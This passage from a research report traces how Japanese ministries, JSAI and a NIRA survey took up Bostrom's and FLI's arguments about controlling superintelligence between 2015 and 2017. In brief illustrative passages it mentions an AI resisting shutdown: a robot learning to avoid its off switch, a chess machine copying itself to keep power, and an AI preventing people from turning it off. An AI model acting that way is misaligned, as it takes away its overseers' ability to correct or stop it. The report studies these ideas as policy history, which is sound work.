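The board seems to have had a similar priority. According to Ema's talk at the Nagoya debate, its final report of March 2017 concentrated on responding to public anxiety about AI. The names of FLI and MIRI therefore show that the board knew about these institutes, but it did not necessarily adopt their arguments.

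The slides also link to a Japanese introduction to the benefits and dangers of AI on FLI's website. Officials could read it for free months before Bostrom's book came out in Japanese.

MIC's council received the fullest official account of Bostrom's argument on 6 November 2017, in *人工知能の倫理：何が問題なのか* ("The ethics of AI: what is the problem?") by Minao Kukita (2017), a philosopher at Nagoya University. His summary of *Superintelligence* covers the singleton, alien final goals, instrumental convergence and the difficulties with both kinds of control. Kukita calls the result 生存のリスク ("survival risk"), the kind of wording Yamakawa had thought might confuse Japanese readers.

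Kukita's section on FLI is more neutral. It covers the organisation's founders and advisers, its two open letters and the Asilomar AI Principles. Kukita translates "value alignment" as 価値との調和, "harmony with values", while the Cabinet Office slides leave it as a loanword.

He also summarises two Japanese books from 2016 that disagree with Bostrom. In an introduction to space ethics, Shinichiro Inaba argued that physical limits would divide self-replicating robots spreading through space into separate communities, which would let them escape the singleton. This is very close to Takahashi's later argument from locality. Toru Nishigaki rejected both optimism and pessimism about superintelligence because he thought machines, unlike living things, cannot have purposes of their own. The warehouse robot that learns to avoid its off switch is a problem for this view too.

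Kukita wrote this paper for the council as an outside researcher. It shows that the argument reached the ministry, but it doesn't represent the ministry's opinion, and it came too late to affect the council's July 2017 report. In his own comment, he said that people in America and Europe seemed to regard AI as a realistic danger, and cited Bostrom and Barrat as examples. He thought the government led most of the safety discussions in Japan, and that there was nothing very large in universities or non-profit organisations.

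His paper also settles a small question about the AI and Society meeting, by naming Takahashi as its co-founder with Tomohiro Inoue.

### MIC's principle of controllability

MIC's first council on AI met from February to June 2016 and had 37 members. It studied "AI networking", meaning AI systems connected to the internet and to one another, and looked ahead to the 2040s. The Cabinet Office slides list its eight draft principles in one line each, and the third is controllability (制御可能性).

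| Principle | What developers should do | Japanese verb |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Ensure that people can explain and verify what the system does | 確保 |
| User assistance | Take care to support users and give them choices | 配慮 |
| Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system | 確保 |
| Security | Ensure that the system is robust and reliable | 確保 |
| Safety | Take care that the system does not injure users or others | 配慮 |
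| Privacy | Take care that the system does not violate anyone's privacy | 配慮 |
| Ethics | Respect human dignity and personal autonomy | 尊重 |
| Accountability | Fulfil their accountability to users | 遂行 |

This version includes no reason for the controllability principle and defines it only as human control. It does not mention any level of intelligence, so it would apply to a superintelligence.

The wording still suggests that the council had ordinary networked systems in mind. Developers must *ensure* control but only *take care* to avoid injuries. This makes sense for a delivery robot, because its maker can fit a reliable off switch but can't guarantee that the robot will never injure anyone. For a superintelligence, control is the unsolved problem, and a developer who could ensure it would have done most of the work that Bostrom asked for. A council worried about superintelligence would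 probably have explained how developers could do this. The word used for control, 制御, is an engineering term, which also fits this reading.

Networks make control harder, even without superintelligence. A hospital's AI might schedule operations according to electricity prices, while the power company's AI sets prices according to demand from hospitals. Each owner can switch off its own system but can't control how the two behave together. Koichi Hori, who advised the subcommittee that drafted MIC's development principles, was worried about such interactions. The 2016 principle refers to control over the "AI network system", so it could cover them, but the one-line version doesn't specify who should have that control when the parts have different owners.

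MIC reorganised the council in October 2016 and asked it to prepare draft guidelines for international discussion. The new council reported in July 2017. Kukita records the report and Ema describes the work in progress, but neither quotes the 2017 wording on controllability, so their accounts don't show whether the council kept the verb "ensure" or what reason it gave.

Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute about a panel on the risks of AI at MIC's forum in March 2017. The panel compared AI to a human subordinate, whose autonomy is useful but also risky, and concluded that people should set appropriate limits on it. In the same discussion, Yamakawa suggested a network kill-switch.

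Comparing an AI system to a subordinate works well for a system that handles customer complaints, because a manager can decide which refunds it may approve alone. The comparison works less well if the subordinate understands the business much better than the manager and has a reason to keep its job. The panel was discussing how much freedom to delegate, so its treatment of control in 2017 still fitted ordinary systems better than superintelligence. At least one panellist, Yamakawa, was nevertheless worried about both.

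### Objections and replies

Danit Gal, who worked on outreach for an AI ethics initiative of the engineers' association IEEE, was the guest at the Nagoya debate. She praised JSAI for holding researchers and their technology to the same high standard, then raised three doubts about Article 9:

- People do not fully understand human intelligence, so how can they build a machine that meets human standards, and is imitating people even desirable?
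- The article might create a double standard by expecting too much of AI. People write the data and algorithms, so how can anyone hold the AI responsible for its decisions?
- Should society treat AI as an equal, as a servant, or as something superior that can make better decisions than people?

Her second doubt is the most serious in practice. If a care robot injures someone, its manufacturer would benefit from the claim that the robot is a member of society with duties of its own. The Cabinet Office slides include the contrary principle that humans should bear responsibility for what artificial agents do, which a Japanese study group took from two applied ethicists. Article 9 doesn't transfer responsibility, since members remain bound by the other eight articles, but it doesn't rule out a transfer.

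Japanese researchers had already given different answers to her third question. Fumio Shimpo's study group on robot law treated robots as servants, proposing principles that put humans first and required robots to obey orders. JSAI was at least willing to consider them as members of society.

Matsuo returned to Japanese culture in his reply and added that Japan had more industrial robots per person than any other country, which he took as a sign of low public resistance. But people can accept robots in factories without wanting to live alongside them. His better reply was that the article applied only if people came to see an AI as they see a human, and that he wanted readers to ask whether this was possible.

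Some in the audience also asked whether the guidelines would restrict members' research, and one wondered whether the committee had confused present AI with future AI. Matsuo had partly answered the first question in his February announcement, saying that JSAI had no immediate plan to check manuscripts or research projects against the guidelines and would consider doing so only if most members and the public wanted it. He described the guidelines as a statement of the obvious, intended to start a conversation. The lack of checks protected researchers' freedom, but it also meant that a member could ignore Article 5 on controllability without formal consequences.

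On the second objection, Article 9 was explicitly about future AI, although it is listed with rules about present-day privacy and contracts. Someone also objected that the guidelines were too hard to understand and that eight items were already too many.

According to another comment, the ethics committee began with the 表紙問題 ("cover problem"), a controversy over sexism on the cover of JSAI's journal. At the debate, Matsuo himself attributed the committee to growing public attention to AI. In either case, the fact that the committee was founded in the year *Superintelligence* came out is not evidence that Bostrom's book inspired it.

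Researchers also worried more generally that rules against harmful AI could stop useful research. The study group AIR, organised by Ema and others, discussed a possible rule against AI that hurts people's feelings when it speaks to them, which might also end research on AI that moves people emotionally. A broad rule on controllability would have the same problem, because the easiest way for a developer to comply would be to make the system less autonomous and therefore less useful. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the system can do, which is a reason to have stricter rules for more capable systems.

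Stories that a company left MIC's process because of the draft guidelines are unconfirmed. The council's attendance lists or a statement from the company could confirm or refute them.

### The meetings of 2017

FLI's Asilomar conference ran from 3 to 7 January, with two days on the results of FLI's research grants and three on beneficial AI. Yamakawa is the source for Matsuo's attendance. He is a good source because the two worked together at WBAI, but an official list of participants would be better.

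Matsuo's attendance at Asilomar shows that he had direct contact with FLI's network, but evidence of an effect on JSAI's guidelines is much harder to find. The committee had revised them in December 2016, before he went. In his February announcement, Matsuo described the December version as final, but in May he said that the committee had made further changes after comments from the journal's editors and the society's board. The meeting could therefore have influenced these late changes, though he credited nobody at Asilomar.

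MIC held its international forum at the University of Tokyo in March. Yamakawa gives the dates as 14 and 15 March, but Kukita gives them as 13 and 14 March. About 200 people filled the hall. The ministry invited participants from G7 countries and the OECD to discuss its planned guidelines. The speakers included Edward Felten, who had worked at the White House science office, Greg Corrado of the Partnership on AI, an industry group, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI.

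Tallinn's presence shows that the ministry, while still drafting, was willing to give FLI a platform. Yamakawa called the foreign visitors' talks impressive but didn't say what Tallinn talked about. Tallinn could have spoken only about research funding, so the invitation alone doesn't show that officials heard the case for controlling superintelligence.

Researchers also met in Japan that spring to discuss the IEEE initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long draft on the ethics of autonomous systems with a chapter on the safety and benefits of AGI. JSAI's *IEEE Workshop in Japan* (2017) names Matsuo, Gal and the neuroscience entrepreneur Ryota Kanai among the people involved. The organisers listed comments individually instead of combining them into a single position, and let participants correct the text from 6 to 15 May. The report is therefore a better record of disagreement than most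 official documents, but no single comment in it can be taken as the Japanese view.

Meetings on beneficial AI and AI development races reportedly followed in Tokyo in October 2017. Establishing who took part and whether anyone discussed the control problem would require the programmes and participant lists.

The Nagoya debate in May is the clearest case of FLI speaking directly to a Japanese audience. Richard Mallah, FLI's director of AI projects, introduced the Asilomar Principles in a video message. About half the audience were not JSAI members. Ema had already told them that the documents from FLI and IEEE, unlike JSAI's, dealt with AGI. JSAI's written reports give Mallah's name and job title but do not record what he said.

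## Signatures, surveys and counts of opinion

Shumpei Kumon and Chiharu Hagi (2016) classified and counted opinions about intelligent machines in essays by 192 writers, nearly all of them from outside Japan. Their study, *AIをどう見るか* ("How to view AI"), was for the think tank NIRA. Kumon proposed a worldwide ban on AGI a year later.

They thought that Japan, although a technological nation, showed little desire to lead internationally, and that it ought to join the debate instead of watching Europe and America settle it. They wanted to find out which questions Japan needed to discuss. They also mentioned that the mass media gave FLI's open letter a lot of attention in 2015. They named no newspapers and may have meant foreign ones, but this is some evidence that the Japanese press covered the letter.

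### The NIRA study

The essays came from Edge.org, a website founded by the literary agent John Brockman. Each year it asks nearly 200 scientists, writers and entrepreneurs one question, which in 2015 was "What do you think about machines that think?" Kumon and Hagi counted 23 AI specialists among the contributors, 76 natural scientists, 68 people from the humanities and social sciences, 14 IT executives or commentators, and 38 others, such as journalists and artists. These add up to 219, more than the number of contributors, because some worked in more than one field. The study's percentages are shares of 219.

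The team coded every essay on four questions:

| Question | Results |
|---|---|
| What kind of AI does the writer picture? | Human-level 37%, narrow 26%, superintelligence 15%, other 23% |
| Will people achieve it? | Yes 56%, no 17%, neutral 16%, other 11% |
| How will it affect society? | Optimistic 35%, neutral 24%, pessimistic 13%, other about 28% |
| What should people do? | Promote it 34%, be cautious 31%, resist it or other about 35% |

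The 56% includes both writers who thought that narrow AI already existed and writers who expected superintelligence, so it doesn't show how many expected AGI.

The coders also defined the superintelligence category a little oddly, as AI that surpasses people and may even have free will, though Bostrom's argument doesn't require free will.

Optimism was the most common view among writers who pictured narrow AI (42%) or human-level AI (39%). Among those who pictured superintelligence, the most common view of its effects was neutral (38%), and 44% favoured caution. Kumon and Hagi conclude that people tend to be more cautious when they picture a more powerful machine.

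This is plausible, but the numbers are small. The published percentages fit a group of 32, of whom 14 favoured caution. If the coders had put four of those 14 in another category, the share would have been 31%, the same as in the whole sample.

### A majority view that few people held

The most common answers to the four questions, taken separately, describe someone who pictures human-level AI, thinks people will achieve it, is optimistic and wants to promote it. Kumon and Hagi then counted complete sets of answers, and a different set came first:

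| AI pictured | Achievable? | Effects | Response | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Yes | Optimistic | Promote | 19 |
| Human-level | Yes | Optimistic | Promote | 16 |
| Human-level | Yes | Neutral | Be cautious | 8 |
| Superintelligence | Yes | Optimistic | Promote | 6 |
| Superintelligence | Yes | Neutral | Be cautious | 5 |
| Human-level | Neutral | Neutral | Be cautious | 5 |

Many of the people who favoured promoting AI were thinking of self-driving cars or a wristband that notices the first signs of an illness. A government that looked at the questions one at a time might miss this and fund AGI research, because experts usually picture human-level AI and usually favour promotion. Kumon and Hagi call this a pitfall of majority voting. It is probably the study's most useful result, because it applies to any survey that asks whether people support "AI" without asking what they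 mean by it.

They also ran a principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of answers that best account for the differences between people. They had expected the kind of AI to matter most, but the writers differed mainly in how they judged its effects and what they wanted to do about it. This makes the link between powerful machines and caution look even weaker.

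AI specialists and IT executives tended to picture more powerful AI than the other contributors did, yet they were more positive about it, which further complicates that link. JSAI's ethics committee had likewise found most of its experts sceptical of the risk. Kumon and Hagi suggest that people whose business depends on AI have high hopes for it. The specialists may also have known more, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

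### The minority around FLI

Five contributors had close ties to FLI. Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre led its campaign, and Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees sat on its scientific advisory board. The coders classed all five as neutral or pessimistic about AI's effects, and as wanting caution or resistance.

Kumon and Hagi call these minority views and say that a majority vote would clearly favour optimism and promotion. They argue against deciding by majority vote and say that, because AI could have very large and irreversible effects on all of humanity, nobody should ignore an opinion merely because few people hold it.

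Their own figures make the minority look larger. Neutral and pessimistic views together make up 37%, compared with 35% for optimistic views. Caution was only three points behind promotion, even without the people who wanted to resist AI. The majority is clearer among complete sets of answers. In the six largest groups, 41 people combined optimism with promotion and 18 combined neutrality with caution, but those groups contain fewer than a third of the writers.

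The argument about irreversibility doesn't depend on these numbers. Voters can usually correct a bad decision at the next election, but they may not get the chance if the decision lets a superintelligence escape control. It makes sense to consider how much people could lose as well as how many are worried.

Deciding which minorities deserve this treatment is harder. Someone could also claim that delaying medical AI would do irreversible harm, because patients would die waiting. To choose between such warnings, people have to examine the reasons behind them. Kumon and Hagi wanted people from many fields to do this together and promptly, instead of leaving it to AI specialists.

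### Checking the codes

Members of the team divided up the essays, coded them using categories the writers had never seen, then settled the codes over several meetings. When a writer didn't address a question, the coders inferred an answer from the rest of the essay. They didn't ask the writers to confirm the results, and the study includes no figure for how often the coders agreed.

The NIRA study places Steve Omohundro among the optimists who want to promote human-level AI. In its summary, he expects machines to rewrite their own software and improve rapidly, but says that AI will never become too powerful to control because it has to obey the laws of physics and mathematics. Yamakawa had presented him very differently a year earlier in the Dentsu-ho interview, as the source of the warning about a chess machine that copies itself to avoid losing power.

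The two accounts are compatible if Omohundro thought the danger was real but people could deal with it. The summary supports this reading, since it says that people must build human values into AI's goals and develop ways to detect and manage harmful systems. These are precautions, so "cautious" would have described his recommendations at least as well as "promote". Someone who saw only the code would not guess that he had helped develop the argument for instrumental convergence. Kumon and Hagi advise anyone quoting a contributor to go back to the original essay, which is also the only way to settle which code fits him.

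Other codes look doubtful even beside the study's own summaries:

- Peter Norvig, Google's research director, is in the group that is optimistic and wants promotion. His summary says that every system has good and bad sides, and recommends promoting AI "cautiously".
- The physicist John Mather is in the same camp, though he expects that people will be no match for thinking machines. He would love to see one as a scientist, which is a different thing from being optimistic about society.
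- Tallinn counts as neutral about AI's effects, and his summary says that humanity might die out.

In all four cases, including Omohundro's, the code makes the writer look more positive about AI than the summary does. Four cases are too few to show that the coders leaned towards optimism throughout, but they are enough to make differences of a few percentage points unreliable.

The study measures mostly Western opinion as a Japanese team understood it. Edge chose the contributors, so they don't represent experts in general or the Japanese public. The appendix on the six largest groups identifies one contributor as Japanese, Joichi Ito, who directed the MIT Media Lab at the time. He wanted people and machines to complement each other, and thought people could be humbler towards machines.

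The appendix is a more valuable record of what reached Japan than the percentages are. It gave Japanese readers a short account of Bostrom's views 16 months before his book came out in translation, including his expectation that AI would go from AGI to superintelligence faster than from its present level to AGI. It describes the control problem as how to transfer human values into software. Tegmark's summary includes the argument that people control tigers because they are more intelligent than tigers, so they might lose control if AI became more intelligent than people.

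The appendix also includes the geographer Laurence Smith's answer that if machines tried to conquer people, people could just turn off the power. None of the summaries explains why a machine with no self-interest might prevent this, so a reader could learn from the study that Bostrom was worried but not why being able to turn off the power didn't reassure him.

### Japanese names on FLI's letter

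FLI's English page for the 2015 open letter lists 86 prominent signatories, with affiliations for all but one. None of the listed affiliations is with an institution in Japan or elsewhere in Asia.

This method ignores nationality. It would miss a Japanese researcher who signed as an employee of an American company.

The bigger limitation is that the 86 are about 1% of the total. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by the Cambridge centre on existential risk, just over 70 people had signed by 11 January 2015. They included the centre's three founders, four of its advisers and several people from FLI, so the early names came largely from a circle of people who already knew each other. Later totals were much larger:

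| Source | Signatures |
|---|---|
| CSER, 11 January 2015 | Over 70 |
| AAAI's printed version, 2015 | Nearly 7,000 |
| FLI's Japanese page, dated October 2017 | 8,000 |
| Counter on FLI's English page | 11,251 |

The full list might contain dozens of signatories who worked in Japan, even though none appear among the 86 prominent names FLI selected. If 1% of 8,000 signatories, or 80 people, worked in Japan, a random sample of 86 would still contain none of them about 42% of the time. FLI's selection was not random, so the absence of Japanese names from it is even weaker evidence about the rest of the list.

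Anyone counting signatories from Japan will have to rely on what the signatories wrote about themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2016) checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has someone review the entries. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or the person has publicly declared that they signed. These checks can catch someone falsely signing as Stephen Hawking, but they may not catch a signatory who lists a former job at the University of Tokyo as current.

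The lack of prominent Japanese names is not evidence of opposition either. The members of JSAI's ethics committee knew the letter and approved of it, and they could support it without signing. Similarly, Norvig and Omohundro signed it but still count as optimists in the NIRA study. The 86 prominent signatories include seven people from that study's six largest groups, and the coders put three of them in groups that wanted to promote AI and four in groups that wanted caution.

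Signatures on a Japanese document would be easier to connect with Japanese opinion. The University of Tokyo's *The Tokyo Statement* invites people to sign and comment in English or Japanese, and has its own list of signatories. The statement is undated, but it is in a set of pages called "Beneficial AI", so it may come from the Tokyo meeting on that subject in October 2017. It calls for worldwide collaboration on developing AI and for every culture and nation to have a voice. A signature would therefore show support for including Japan in the debate, which Kumon and Hagi had also wanted, but little about whether the signer feared superintelligence.

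### Dates for AGI

Yamakawa's answer to the survey by Bostrom and others at Oxford is the clearest case of a Japanese researcher giving a date for human-level AGI. He told the Future of Life Institute that around 2011–12 he had estimated 2023. By 2017 he was inclined to agree with Kurzweil's date of 2029, and WBAI's official goal was about 2030.

Yamakawa expected AGI in 11 or 12 years when he answered the survey, and still put it about 12 years away when he spoke to FLI. Deep learning had transformed the field in between, and he said that AI had progressed more explosively than his laboratory anticipated. The comparison is rough because he also said in 2017 that AGI might arrive soon.

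WBAI's 2030 date for AGI is both a goal and a forecast. Yamakawa described it as the average of estimates by people involved in the organisation, and people who expect AGI to take a century are unlikely to join a group that is trying to build it. He openly said that WBAI, as an organisation that promotes AGI, was not going to announce that AGI would be possible in 100 years. The average also doesn't show how much the estimates varied, since guesses of 2020, 2025 and 2045 would produce the same result as three guesses of 2030.

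FLI had asked for the odds of human-level AGI within ten years, by 2040 and by 2100. Yamakawa answered with dates instead of odds. The difference matters for safety because someone who thinks AGI will most likely arrive in 2050 may still see a 10% chance of it by 2030, which could be enough reason to start work on control.

He noted that the Asilomar conference had not reached a consensus on timing either. He thought the public could still benefit from hearing technical experts disagree calmly, since the media tended to stir up controversy about everything. This was one of his reasons for starting the singularity series in JSAI's journal.

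### What a survey of Japanese opinion would have to ask

Neither the Edge essays nor the signatures can show what the Japanese public or most Japanese researchers believed. A representative survey could, but much would depend on its wording. When FLI asked Yamakawa how likely it was that badly designed or badly operated AI would have negative consequences, he said "practically 100%", but he was including small ones, such as a company losing a lot of money. A newspaper report that he was nearly certain of harm from AI would have been accurate but misleading.

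"Control" would be a difficult word in such a survey because its associations were changing. In Yamakawa's account, people in Japan were arguing about jobs in 2015. Around 2016 they turned to self-driving cars and the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to save when someone must die. By 2017 they were discussing whether people could understand and control AI. A respondent who worried that year about losing control of AI might still have been thinking of self-driving cars.

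A useful questionnaire would therefore describe the AI and how it might go wrong. It could ask whether and when people expect an AI more capable than humans at nearly everything, and whether they think such an AI would let its makers switch it off if they had chosen its goal badly. Asking about the "singularity" would be a poor substitute, since a person can believe Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045 and look forward to it.
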